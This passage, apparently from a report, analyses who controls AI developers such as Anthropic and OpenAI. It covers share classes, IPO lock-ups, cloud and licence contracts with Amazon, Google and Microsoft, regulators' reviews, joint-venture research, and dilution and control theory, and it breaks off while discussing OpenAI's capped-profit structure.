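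Anthropic's seven founders have to wait longer. They can transfer up to 29% of their locked-up shares after the first-quarter 2027 results or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first. They can transfer the rest after the third-quarter results or 365 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first. The lock-up therefore lasts at most a year, and it matters much less for long-term control than the limit on selling inside Founder LLC, which lasts as long as the founders want to keep their votes there.

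Amazon and Google can change the distribution of votes in Anthropic by selling their shares. Both hold Class N stock, which becomes voting Class A stock only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it, so Amazon cannot gain votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary. Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

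Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion and Google's by about $1.8 billion, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Amazon therefore owns about 1.9 billion shares and Google about 1.8 billion. There are roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares.

If one outsider bought Amazon's whole stake, Class A would grow to about 9.4 billion shares and the buyer would own about 20% of the class. If Anthropic has kept its 85% threshold for changes to the Trust and counts only Class A votes, that buyer could block a change alone, which Amazon cannot do with the same shares. If Amazon and Google both sold everything, the founders' part of Class A would fall from about 22% to 15%, barely enough to block a change even if all seven voted together. Their special share would still give them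 about 58% of the vote on general matters.

Such a sale would take time and could depress the price, and neither company has announced one. Amazon may acquire more shares. It would own 23.8% if it converted all its notes, but it has kept an ownership cap that currently prevents this. Financial Express also reports that the lock-up did not cover the Class N shares Anthropic was selling privately alongside the listing, though securities law still limits their resale.

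### When a founder leaves and the shares stay

Transfer limits apply to shares, but much of an AI startup's value lies in its people, who can leave without selling their shares. Investors in Recurrent AI, a Chinese company that made software for sales teams, faced this problem when its co-founder Yang Zhilin started Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, soon became far more valuable than Recurrent.

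In November 2024, Chinese media reported that five of Recurrent's investors, including GSR Ventures, had begun arbitration in Hong Kong against Yang and his co-founder Zhang Yutao. The investors argued that the two had started Moonshot and raised money for it without first getting the required waivers from Recurrent's investors. The founders' lawyers said the claim had no legal or factual basis. The media later reported that the investors had withdrawn the case, although a related dispute continued over Moonshot shares that had gone to Zhang Yutong, a former GSR partner.

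The arbitration produced no public ruling, so it does not show whether the founders broke their contracts. But it illustrates the bargaining problem that Chemla and colleagues described. A waiver is a kind of consent right, and it was worth much more after Moonshot succeeded than when Yang was deciding to leave. New investors in a startup therefore have good reason to ask for signed waivers from the founder's previous backers before investing.

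Investors usually try to keep founders through vesting, under which founders earn their shares over several years and lose the unearned part if they leave. Investors may also ask founders to promise not to compete. Vesting does little to keep a founder who expects their next company to be worth ten times as much. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, generally refuses to enforce employees' promises not to compete.

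### How long joint ventures last

Joint ventures provide the best long-run evidence on shared ownership, though researchers have defined the end of a venture differently. In *Joint Venture Survival in Multinational Corporations* (1971), Lawrence Franko examined about 1,100 ventures of American companies. He called a venture unstable if the American parent sold it, closed it, or moved its stake across 50% or 95%. A little under a third met that definition.

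Bruce Kogut studied 92 manufacturing ventures in *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* (1991). By the end of his study, about 40% had ended in acquisition and about 30% had dissolved. Kogut argued that many of the acquisitions were part of the reason for having a joint venture, so counting all of these endings as failures, at around 70%, would overstate the failure rate.

Kogut compared a joint venture to an option. A company enters an uncertain market by paying for part of a business, and it can buy the rest if the market turns out well. As this predicts, he found that unexpected growth in a venture's market made an acquisition more likely. Unexpectedly weak sales, however, did not make dissolution more likely, perhaps because partners with an option can wait to see whether the market recovers.

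In *Is Your Strategic Alliance Really a Sale?* (1995), McKinsey consultants Joel Bleeke and David Ernst put the median life of an alliance at about seven years and found that nearly 80% of joint ventures eventually ended with one partner selling to another. They advised companies to work out before signing whether they were likely to be the buyer or the seller. The figures come from McKinsey's work on large corporate alliances, so they may not describe smaller ones well.

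Jean-François Hennart, Dong-Jae Kim and Ming Zeng (1998) separated sales from closures in *The Impact of Joint Venture Status on the Longevity of Japanese Stakes in U.S. Manufacturing Affiliates*. Japanese companies gave up stakes in joint ventures more often than they gave up wholly owned subsidiaries, but only because they sold them more often. Joint ventures were not more likely to close. A study that combined sales and closures would have made joint ventures look much less healthy as businesses than they were.

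In *Knowledge, Bargaining Power, and the Instability of International Joint Ventures* (1997), Andrew Inkpen and Paul Beamish counted a major change in the partners' relationship as instability only if at least one partner had not planned it and thought it premature. A buyout that both partners had expected from the start would not count, even though it ended the joint venture. This is a better definition of failure, but it is hard to apply because researchers need to know what the partners intended years earlier.

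Inkpen and Beamish also proposed that partnerships become unstable when one partner no longer needs the other. For example, a foreign company might supply technology and rely on a local company's knowledge of the market. Once the foreign company has learned enough about the market, it can demand better terms or leave. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how often this happens.

Other studies looked at which ventures are most likely to end. In *How to Make a Global Joint Venture Work* (1982), J. Peter Killing studied 37 ventures and found that those run mainly by one parent tended to do better than those managed jointly. In *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (1996), Seung Ho Park and Michael Russo followed 204 electronics ventures and found that those between competitors were more likely to fail. This is worrying for AI, where a cloud company may invest in a developer while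 selling rival models. In *Effect of Equity Ownership on the Survival of International Joint Ventures* (2004), Charles Dhanaraj and Beamish found that foreign affiliates in which a Japanese company held only a small stake ended most often, while those with a Japanese stake above 80% lasted about as long as wholly owned ones.

These results favor a dominant owner, but partners may choose to share control equally in the most uncertain projects because neither wants to bear the risk alone. Such projects would end more often however control was divided. The studies also mostly cover manufacturers in the late twentieth century, so their exact rates are a poor guide to an AI company today.

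### Argo AI

Argo AI, which developed self-driving technology in Pittsburgh, is one of the clearest cases of strict joint control over an AI developer. Bryan Salesky, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, and Peter Rander, who had worked on Uber's, founded it in 2016. In February 2017 Ford announced a $1 billion investment over five years and became the majority owner.

Volkswagen agreed in 2019 to join Ford as an owner of Argo. It promised $1 billion in funding, contributed its own self-driving unit, which the companies valued at $1.6 billion, and agreed to buy $500 million of Argo shares from Ford. When the deal closed in June 2020, the two carmakers had equal stakes that together made up a large majority. Each had two of the seven board seats, and Argo had the other three. Ford no longer controlled Argo alone, so it stopped reporting the company as a subsidiary.

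The arrangement made economic sense because developing a self-driving system was expensive and both carmakers could use it in different vehicles and markets. Argo could also raise money elsewhere. The ride-hailing company Lyft took a small stake in 2021 as part of a deal to put Argo's cars on its network, and Argo's leaders discussed listing the company.

By 2022 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, had concluded that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off, and that Ford would not necessarily have to develop the technology itself. Ford preferred to spend on driver-assistance systems that it could sell sooner. Argo had failed to attract new investors, and Volkswagen also decided not to invest more. In October 2022 the owners announced that Argo would close. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and both carmakers offered jobs to some of Argo's roughly 2,000 employees.

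Nobody has reported a deadlock over strategy or a buy-sell offer at Argo. Formal exit clauses would have been of limited use, because neither owner wanted to buy the other's half. Each had a veto but could not use it to make the other keep funding Argo. When one of two funders leaves, the other has to double its contribution to keep spending at the same level.

Argo would count as a dissolution in Kogut's data, but Ford recovered some of the expertise it had paid for. In 2023 Ford set up a subsidiary, Latitude AI, staffed it with about 550 former Argo employees, and had them work on the nearer-term products it now preferred.

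### Applying this to companies with many investors

Anthropic and OpenAI are less exposed to Argo's problem because they have many sources of money. A joint venture can close when one of its two parents leaves, but when FTX left Anthropic, a few dozen other investors replaced it. Most votes among many shareholders also need only a majority, so a disagreement between two of them rarely stops the company. The high voting thresholds that protect Anthropic's Trust are an exception, so the evidence on deadlock is more relevant to them.

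Joint ventures also have parent companies that can take the business back. If a carmaker buys out its partner, the venture becomes one of the carmaker's departments. No investor in Anthropic could do this without the agreement of the founders and, in practice, the board. We therefore cannot use a survival rate for joint ventures to estimate how likely either Anthropic or OpenAI is to close or to end up with a single owner.

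Franko's method is more useful here because it counts changes of control at businesses that survive. The terms of control at OpenAI changed in the reorganisation of October 2025, and Anthropic added its founders' share in 2026, but both companies kept operating. Counting such changes across many AI developers would give a better estimate of how long today's arrangements will last than counting closures, but there are still too few developers, with histories too short, to give a reliable rate.

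Inkpen and Beamish's explanation probably applies best to the relationship between an AI developer and its main cloud partner. The developer needs computers and cash, and the partner needs good models to sell. If the developer finds other suppliers, or the partner trains equally good models, one side will want new terms. How easily it can get them will depend mostly on the computing and licence contracts, since a partner such as Amazon has almost no votes to bargain with.

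## Investor influence through computing and licence contracts

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their Class N stock has no votes except where the law requires them. Both companies sell Anthropic computing power, resell its Claude models and develop competing ones, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) describes. Microsoft does all three too, and has a longer history with OpenAI. Each of these investors can influence a developer through its contracts, mainly by refusing something the developer needs.

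Threatening to refuse gives an investor bargaining power only if the developer believes the investor would do it. A cloud company will have trouble convincing the developer if it would lose as much as the developer by withholding servers. Contract terms therefore differ in how much power they give investors, as well as in which decisions they affect.

| Contract term | Decision it affects | What the investor can credibly threaten |
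|---|---|---|
| Supply of most computing power | How large a model to train and how many customers to serve | To refuse extra capacity, or to deliver it slowly |
| Exclusive supply, or a right of first refusal | Which other suppliers to use | To refuse a waiver, or to sue |
| Licence to the models | Whether to break with the investor | To keep selling the models without the developer |
| Consent or equal-treatment terms on sales | Which partners to work with, and where to release a product first | To withhold consent |
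| Share of revenue | Prices and sales channels | Very little, because the payment is automatic |
| Consultation or advance notice | The timing of major decisions | Nothing directly, though it has time to use its other rights |
| Money released in stages | Next year's spending | To withhold the next payment |

A cloud company usually can't cut off servers it has already agreed to supply without breaking its contract, so its influence comes from the developer's next order. In late 2023, AI developers were waiting several months to rent AI chips from the major clouds, so a supplier could do real harm by serving other customers first.

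A licence matters most if an investor's relationship with a developer breaks down, because without one, the investor loses access to the developer's models. Nadella said in November 2023 that Microsoft had the rights, people and computers to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared.

Revenue shares change which sales are worth making. Suppose a developer owes an investor 20% of its revenue, and a $100 sale costs $85 to serve. The developer would have made $15, but it owes $20, so it loses $5. It has to charge $106.25 to break even. If it owed 20% of its profit instead, it would pay $3 and keep $12, so the sale would still be worth making.

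Staged funding gives an investor the most power when the developer is short of money. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion available immediately and $30 billion if Anthropic meets milestones. Amazon invested another $5 billion and may invest up to $20 billion more. But thezvi calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic still had $131 billion in hand before it listed. Google could therefore withhold its $30 billion without forcing Anthropic to change its plans.

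### What American officials found in the contracts

Most of these contracts are confidential. The best public account of them is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a staff report published in January 2025 by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. The FTC can order companies to answer questions for a study even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Anthropic, asking for their agreements, the reasons behind them, details of governance rights and regular meetings, and their own analyses of competition. The companies sent material until September 2024.

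The staff found that the cloud companies had rights to consult the developers they partnered with, receive information from them and restrict some of their dealings with others, though not every partnership included all of these rights. At least one let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. One contract effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before it was available on the cloud company's, so the developer could not try the model on its own customers first to watch for problems unless the cloud company agreed.

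The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. Google had publicly invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic by the time of the report, and Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Amazon had invested $8 billion. Before Amazon invested the second half, Anthropic had already committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. One cloud company noted internally that it was taking little risk, because it could resell the servers or use them itself if its partner ran out of money. Having these other uses for the servers also strengthens the company's position in a dispute with its partner.

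Cloud companies learned a lot about their partners. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and revenue, which would help it judge how badly the developer needed more capacity. One cloud company described the relationship as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Some partnerships also gave the investor access to research methods or let the companies exchange engineers, and one investor saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own models were competitive. If they became competitive, it would need the developer less. Inkpen and Beamish expected this kind of change to make joint ventures unstable.

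FTC staff blacked out names, prices and many of the terms in the report to protect the companies' trade secrets. For example, the report quotes an employee's complaint that steep discounts were encouraging a few large customers to hoard scarce chips, but it omits the size of the discounts. It also uses phrases such as "at least one partnership", so readers cannot tell which of Microsoft, Amazon and Google held a particular right. The report therefore does not establish that Amazon or Google can require Anthropic to consult them.

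The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to let the staff publish the report, but two of them, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected to the part about possible future harm to competition. Ferguson thought the study was too narrow to support broad conclusions about the industry (Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore, 2025, *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*). That is a fair criticism of the predictions, such as the suggestion that cloud companies might restrict supplies to their partners' rivals. It applies much less to the description of the contracts, because the staff based that largely on the companies' own documents.

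### How OpenAI loosened its ties to Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement several times since 2019. British competition officials published much of the early history, and the companies announced the later changes.

| Date | Computing power | Licence and payments |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider | Microsoft alone may sell the resulting technology |
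| March 2021 | Microsoft stays exclusive | OpenAI gains some rights to sell it too |
| January 2023 | OpenAI must buy a series of supercomputers from Microsoft | Microsoft has an exclusive licence, with an exception for AGI, under a contract lasting until 2030 |
| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | The licence continues |
| October 2025 | OpenAI can buy elsewhere, but orders another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services | Microsoft has rights to the models until 2032, including any AGI |
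| April 2026 | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud | The licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft end in 2030 |

The 2019 and 2021 contracts also let Microsoft appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board. Microsoft never did, and the companies dropped this right in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. Microsoft's power increasingly came from being the only supplier of computing to OpenAI, whose needs were growing very quickly.

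In January 2025 Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI obtain more computing power elsewhere, mainly for research and training. This allowed for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. Microsoft had the right to supply any other new capacity before OpenAI could go to anyone else. It also remained the exclusive host of OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their software.

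Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology had an unusual exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, so in principle the directors could keep its most valuable technology from its largest investor by declaring that OpenAI had done so. However, Microsoft would have had strong reasons to contest the declaration, and OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's computers.

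The October 2025 agreement took that decision away from OpenAI's directors. Fortune reported that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 whatever the panel found. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's Foundation kept its power to choose the company's directors, but they could no longer use AGI as a reason to withhold a model from Microsoft.

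OpenAI soon tested its freedom to work with Microsoft's competitors. In early 2026 Amazon announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). A lawsuit could have hurt OpenAI, in which Microsoft owned a large stake.

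Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract again in April. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced, OpenAI's products will still appear first on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a total limit, and Microsoft will stop sharing revenue with OpenAI.

These payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Willison (2026) notes that in February the companies said the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed, and concludes that the April terms ended the AGI clause. Directions on Microsoft agrees. Both are clearly right about the payments, but Microsoft's announcement does not mention the research methods, so the panel may still have a role there.

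### Why British officials found influence but not control

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is the most detailed official judgement of Microsoft's power over OpenAI. The CMA, Britain's competition authority, began looking at the partnership in December 2023, after Microsoft had helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. It was too late to review that first step, so the CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft had since gained *de facto* control (the power to determine OpenAI's policy), as the law firm Macfarlanes explains.

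The investigators examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, its supply of computers and its licence. They concluded that Microsoft could use its supply of computers to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI, although they removed most of the examples from the published decision. OpenAI first argued that Microsoft did not have even material influence over it, but later in the case, in September 2024, it described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs. OpenAI was seeking more freedom to buy computing power at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise the pressure it was under.

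The evidence on sales was mixed. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company built its product using OpenAI's ordinary API instead. But when Apple wanted to put ChatGPT on its devices, Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make the deal. The redactions make it hard to tell how often Microsoft said no.

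The CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" but not control. OpenAI chose which models to develop, made some deals that did not suit Microsoft, and had found new investors and suppliers. The CMA relied particularly on the changes the companies made in January 2025, during the investigation. Its conclusion therefore applies to the partnership as of March 2025 and does not settle whether Microsoft had control in 2023, when OpenAI had nowhere else to buy computing power.

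Critics suspected political pressure, and Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove said technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to weaken the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Officials had been gathering evidence for about fifteen months before the formal inquiry, which opened on March 4 and ended the next day, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*. The length of the formal inquiry is therefore little guide to how carefully they worked.

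The CMA had already closed its inquiries into Anthropic's partnerships with Google and Amazon in 2024. It found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. It could not review the Amazon deal because Anthropic's British sales and the two companies' combined market share were too small, so it did not have to decide whether Amazon had influence. Amazon's clearance is therefore weak evidence that its contracts gave it little power.

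### Do these contracts amount to joint control?

OpenAI's position before 2025 is the best argument that computing and licence contracts can give an investor control. OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission to use anyone else's computers, and Microsoft needed OpenAI's models for its own products. Under the European Commission's merger notice, economic dependence can lead to control, for example when a very important long-term supply contract, together with a link such as a shareholding, lets a supplier exercise decisive influence over its customer.

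A narrow right can also become powerful at the right moment. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the planned restructuring as leverage to increase its influence. The CMA removed the details but called the right a type of financial investor protection. OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could raise money on ordinary terms, but this required both companies' agreement. After nearly a year of negotiation, Microsoft obtained a $250 billion order from OpenAI and rights to its models that would survive AGI.

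Microsoft did not have joint control of OpenAI in the strict sense, because it could not block OpenAI's budget, business plan or choice of senior managers. It had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. Microsoft could make some of OpenAI's plans impossible or expensive, but OpenAI could choose among the rest without Microsoft's approval.

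Anthropic is less dependent on any single supplier. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, the company's amended prospectus shows that it owes its three main cloud providers at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses what it has ordered:

| Cloud company | Minimum commitment | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | 44% |
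| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 40% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 16% |

Larger totals for Anthropic's computing deals include more contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts all of the deals together at about $800 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters reported a figure of $518 billion over ten years from an earlier, confidential prospectus, with about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Some of the larger totals include spending that Anthropic may never have to make.

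Buying from three cloud companies reduces the influence each has over Anthropic. If Amazon demanded a say over Anthropic's products in return for more servers, Anthropic could place its next order with Google or Microsoft. It already runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But the option to switch protects Anthropic better over several years than over several weeks, because switching takes time, especially if engineers have to rewrite software for different chips. FTC staff found signs that OpenAI was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to do so in 2019. Anthropic also says that customers have consistently wanted more than its computers could handle, so it has little spare capacity to use during a move.

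The cloud companies depend on Anthropic too. Sean notes that Anthropic pays them only as they deliver capacity, so a supplier that holds back servers also gives up revenue. Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $158 billion at the offer price. If a dispute reduced Anthropic's share price by 10%, Amazon's stake would lose nearly $16 billion in value. That is more than the $11 billion a year Amazon would receive from its $110 billion contract if Anthropic spent the money evenly over a decade.

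PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, warns that either Amazon or Google could hurt Anthropic's sales and funding at the same time, because they are both its largest investors and its largest sources of revenue. Amazon could survive a complete break much more easily than Anthropic could, but a break would be so expensive for both that Amazon can hardly threaten one routinely. Slower deliveries or a higher price on the next contract are more believable threats because they would cost Amazon less.

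Neither Amazon nor Google therefore seems to share control of Anthropic in the strict sense. They could put much more pressure on the company by acting together, since they account for 84% of its minimum commitments to the three clouds. But they compete for its business, and each would gain if Anthropic moved an order away from the other. Nolan reports that Google has also agreed to own no more than 15% of the company.

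The commitments can influence Anthropic even if no supplier makes a threat. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they would squeeze the company's margins if demand slowed. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice the company's annualised revenue in spring 2026. If Anthropic then held back a new model for six months, it could owe around $50 billion on those deals while it waited for the model's extra sales.

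Anthropic could probably afford one such delay. Based on figures in Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, it raised about $105 billion more by selling shares in November. Google and Microsoft were among the buyers in the private part of the sale. Repeated or longer delays would be harder to pay for, and directors appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to consider those costs just as investors' directors would.

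## How new funding changes who controls

OpenAI was on course to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). A developer that spends much more than it earns has to raise the difference, mostly by selling new shares. This can change who controls the company in two ways. New shares dilute existing holders by reducing the percentage each one owns. New funding can also lead to renegotiation, because new investors may refuse to pay unless existing holders give up some of their rights.

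### How dilution works

Suppose founders own 60 of a company's 100 shares. In return for funding, the company issues investors 25 new shares, which make up 20% of the new total of 125. The founders still have 60 shares, but their stake has fallen from 60% to 48%. If new shares make up 20% of the total after every later round too, the founders' stake shrinks by a fifth each time, and after *n* rounds they hold 60% × 0.8ⁿ.

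| Rounds completed | Founders' votes at one a share | Can they win an ordinary vote alone? | Can they block a 75% vote? | Founders' votes at ten a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | Yes | Yes | 94% |
| 1 | 48% | No | Yes | 90% |
| 2 | 38.4% | No | Yes | 86% |
| 3 | 30.7% | No | Yes | 82% |
| 4 | 24.6% | No | No | 77% |

If each share carries one vote, the founders lose their majority in the first round and their veto in the fourth. They also lose much of their say over later rounds once they fall below half of the votes. A company that has issued all the shares its charter allows needs shareholder approval to issue more. Founders with 60% of the votes can block that approval, but at 48% they can be outvoted unless their class votes separately.

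The price of the new shares determines how fast this happens. A company that needs $100 million has to sell 20% of itself if investors value it at $500 million including the new money, but only 10% if they value it at $1 billion. In the second case the founders would still have 54% after the first round.

Rights that depend on a percentage can disappear through dilution alone. For example, a contract may let an investor appoint a director only while it owns at least 5% of the company. Rights that belong to a class of shares, such as the rights to choose directors at Anthropic and OpenAI, survive dilution. The founders' separate class vote on a merger would be as strong at 24.6% as at 60%. The fixed percentage that Anthropic's founders hold also survives, whereas ten-vote stock gradually carries a smaller share of the votes.

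Shareholders can keep their percentage of a company by buying the same percentage of each new round, and many investors negotiate the right to do so. But a shareholder with 26% of OpenAI would have had to pay about $32 billion to do this in the company's $122 billion round of March 2026.

Startup contracts also commonly include "anti-dilution" protection, which compensates earlier investors when the company sells new shares for less than they paid. Despite the name, it does nothing when the price has gone up, however many shares the company issues. Bengtsson and Sensoy (2009), in *Changing the Nexus*, found it in almost all of the 227 venture contracts they studied. In its strictest form, which 9% of the contracts had, an investor who paid $10 a share would get twice as many ordinary shares if the next investors paid $5. Under "pay-to-play" terms, which 23% of the contracts had, investors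 lose special rights if they don't contribute to later rounds.

### Why earlier investors give up rights

Suppose a startup's early investors are entitled to the first $50 million from any sale of the company. Its product has failed, and a buyer would pay only $20 million today. With another $10 million, the company could finish a better product and be worth $40 million. The investment would add $20 million in value, but a new investor who ranks behind the early investors would get nothing back, because the early investors would take the whole $40 million.

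The early investors can solve this by letting the newcomer be paid first. If the newcomer takes the first $15 million, it makes a profit of $5 million, and the early investors get $25 million instead of $20 million, even though they gave up a right. A newcomer in this position could also ask for a board seat or an end to someone's veto.

Changes this drastic are rare. Companies cannot take away an earlier investor's contractual rights without consent, and Bengtsson and Sensoy found that earlier investors gave up shares or all their special rights in only 6% of cases. In about half of cases, they accepted smaller changes, which usually made the old contract more like the new one. Both outcomes were more common when a company's valuation had not risen. In the published version, Bengtsson and Sensoy (2015) report that after poor performance, earlier investors tended either to let new investors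 be paid first or to give up all their rights.

The study covers payouts because the documents did not always include voting and board rights, so it is only indirect evidence about control. Most of the contracts date from 2006 and 2007. The sample also includes few companies in trouble, since 78% of the funding rounds were at a higher valuation than the previous round.

Shareholders can also exchange control rights for money. *Renegotiation of Cash Flow Rights in the Sale of VC-Backed Firms* (Broughman and Fried, 2010) covers 50 Silicon Valley companies sold in 2003 and 2004. In 11 of the sales, the venture investors gave up an average of $3.7 million, or about 11% of what their contracts owed them, to founders and other ordinary shareholders. These concessions were about $1.5 million larger when the investors lacked a majority on the board and needed someone else's vote to sell. In the other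 39 sales, the investors received everything they were owed. The power to block a sale therefore seems to have been worth something to founders, but usually not much.

### Aghion and Bolton's model

Founders and investors cannot foresee every situation, so they cannot avoid renegotiation by agreeing at the start on what the company would do in each one. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, gives the example of a 1980 contract between IBM and Microsoft, which could not have provided for the rise of the internet. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. The parties can still agree on who will make the decisions that the contract doesn't cover, for example by dividing up votes and board seats.

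In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton asked who should have this power. In their model, a founder with no money needs funding from an investor. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the founder also cares about private benefits from the project, such as satisfaction or a better reputation, which the founder cannot transfer.

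Hart illustrates the conflict with a founder who owns 10% of a project and would get a private benefit worth $100 from continuing it. If continuing would lose $200, the founder and investor together would do better to stop, but the founder bears only $20 of the loss and wants to continue. If continuing would lose only $80, the founder's benefit is larger than the loss, so they should continue, but the investor would stop the project to save $72.

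Bargaining can prevent the founder's mistake more easily than the investor's. If a founder in control is about to continue a project that would lose $200, the investor can offer between $80 and $180 to stop it, and both will gain. If an investor in control is about to close the project that would lose $80, the founder would have to offer at least $72 to keep it open, and doesn't have the money. Giving the investor control in every situation can therefore destroy projects that were worth keeping.

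Giving the founder control in every situation causes a different problem. The founder can demand a payment each time the investor wants to stop a wasteful project, so the investor may never get its money back. Goldstein explains Aghion and Bolton's solution in *Financial Contracting*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as Hart's article. The founder has control when the company does well, and the investor takes over when it does badly, because that is when the investor is more likely to make the right choice. Ordinary loans work similarly, since lenders can seize a company's assets only if it fails to pay. The investor's control in bad times also lets the founder promise a higher return, so some projects get funding that otherwise would not.

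### Large capital needs and competing investors

The amount of control that investors need depends on how much money the company needs. Suppose an AI developer has an equal chance of turning out strong, middling or weak. The most that investors can expect to receive, in billions of dollars, depends on who is in control:

| Outcome | Founders in control | Investors in control |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 15 | 18 |
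| Middling | 9 | 12 |
| Weak | 0 | 6 |

If the founders always stay in control, investors receive $8 billion on average, so the founders can raise up to that much without giving up any control. To raise $10 billion, they must let investors take over in the weak outcome. To raise $11 billion, they must also give up control in the middling outcome, and to raise $12 billion, they must give it up in all three. No investor would provide $13 billion on any terms.

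The model therefore predicts that investors will get more control at companies that need very large sums, if those sums are also large compared with the company's expected earnings. A developer that needed $100 billion and was almost sure to make $1 trillion could promise investors a safe return without giving them any control.

Competition among investors helps founders who have room to bargain. If many investors want to provide $8 billion, the founders can choose one that asks for no control. If only one investor is willing, it may insist on control even though it would recover its money without it. But competition does not help founders who need $12 billion, because investors would lose money with anything less than full control.

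Actual venture contracts fit the model fairly well. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) examined 213 investments in 119 companies and found that investors typically got full control if a company did badly and gave up most of their control if it did very well. For example, some contracts gave investors control of the board if profits fell below a set level. According to Hart, investors also had less control in later rounds, when a company needed less cash relative to its prospects.

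*Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) found a different pattern. Founders usually control a startup's first board. After the second round of funding, an independent director typically holds the deciding vote between founders and investors, and later the investors take control. The two results may be compatible if companies that keep having to raise money are often those that can't yet support themselves. Either way, a startup's survival doesn't guarantee that its founders will regain control.

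The typical funding round in Kaplan and Stromberg's study was $4.5 million, so their exact results are weak evidence about an AI developer raising $100 billion. The model also includes only the founder and the investor. At OpenAI, a charity had control, and state officials had a say in what it could give up.

### OpenAI from 2015 to the recapitalisation

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Nobody owned shares in it, so donors could not dilute one another, but it had nothing to offer investors who wanted a return. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that it controlled. The subsidiary capped investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

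This "capped-profit" company was an unusual version of a contract whose terms depend on performance. Venture investors normally take control if a company fails, but OpenAI's investors would not. If it succeeded spectacularly, they would have to give up any profit above the cap. Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, which similarly limited what Microsoft would gain from the greatest success. These terms were easier to accept in 2019, when such success seemed remote, than in 2024, when investors were paying for the chance of it.

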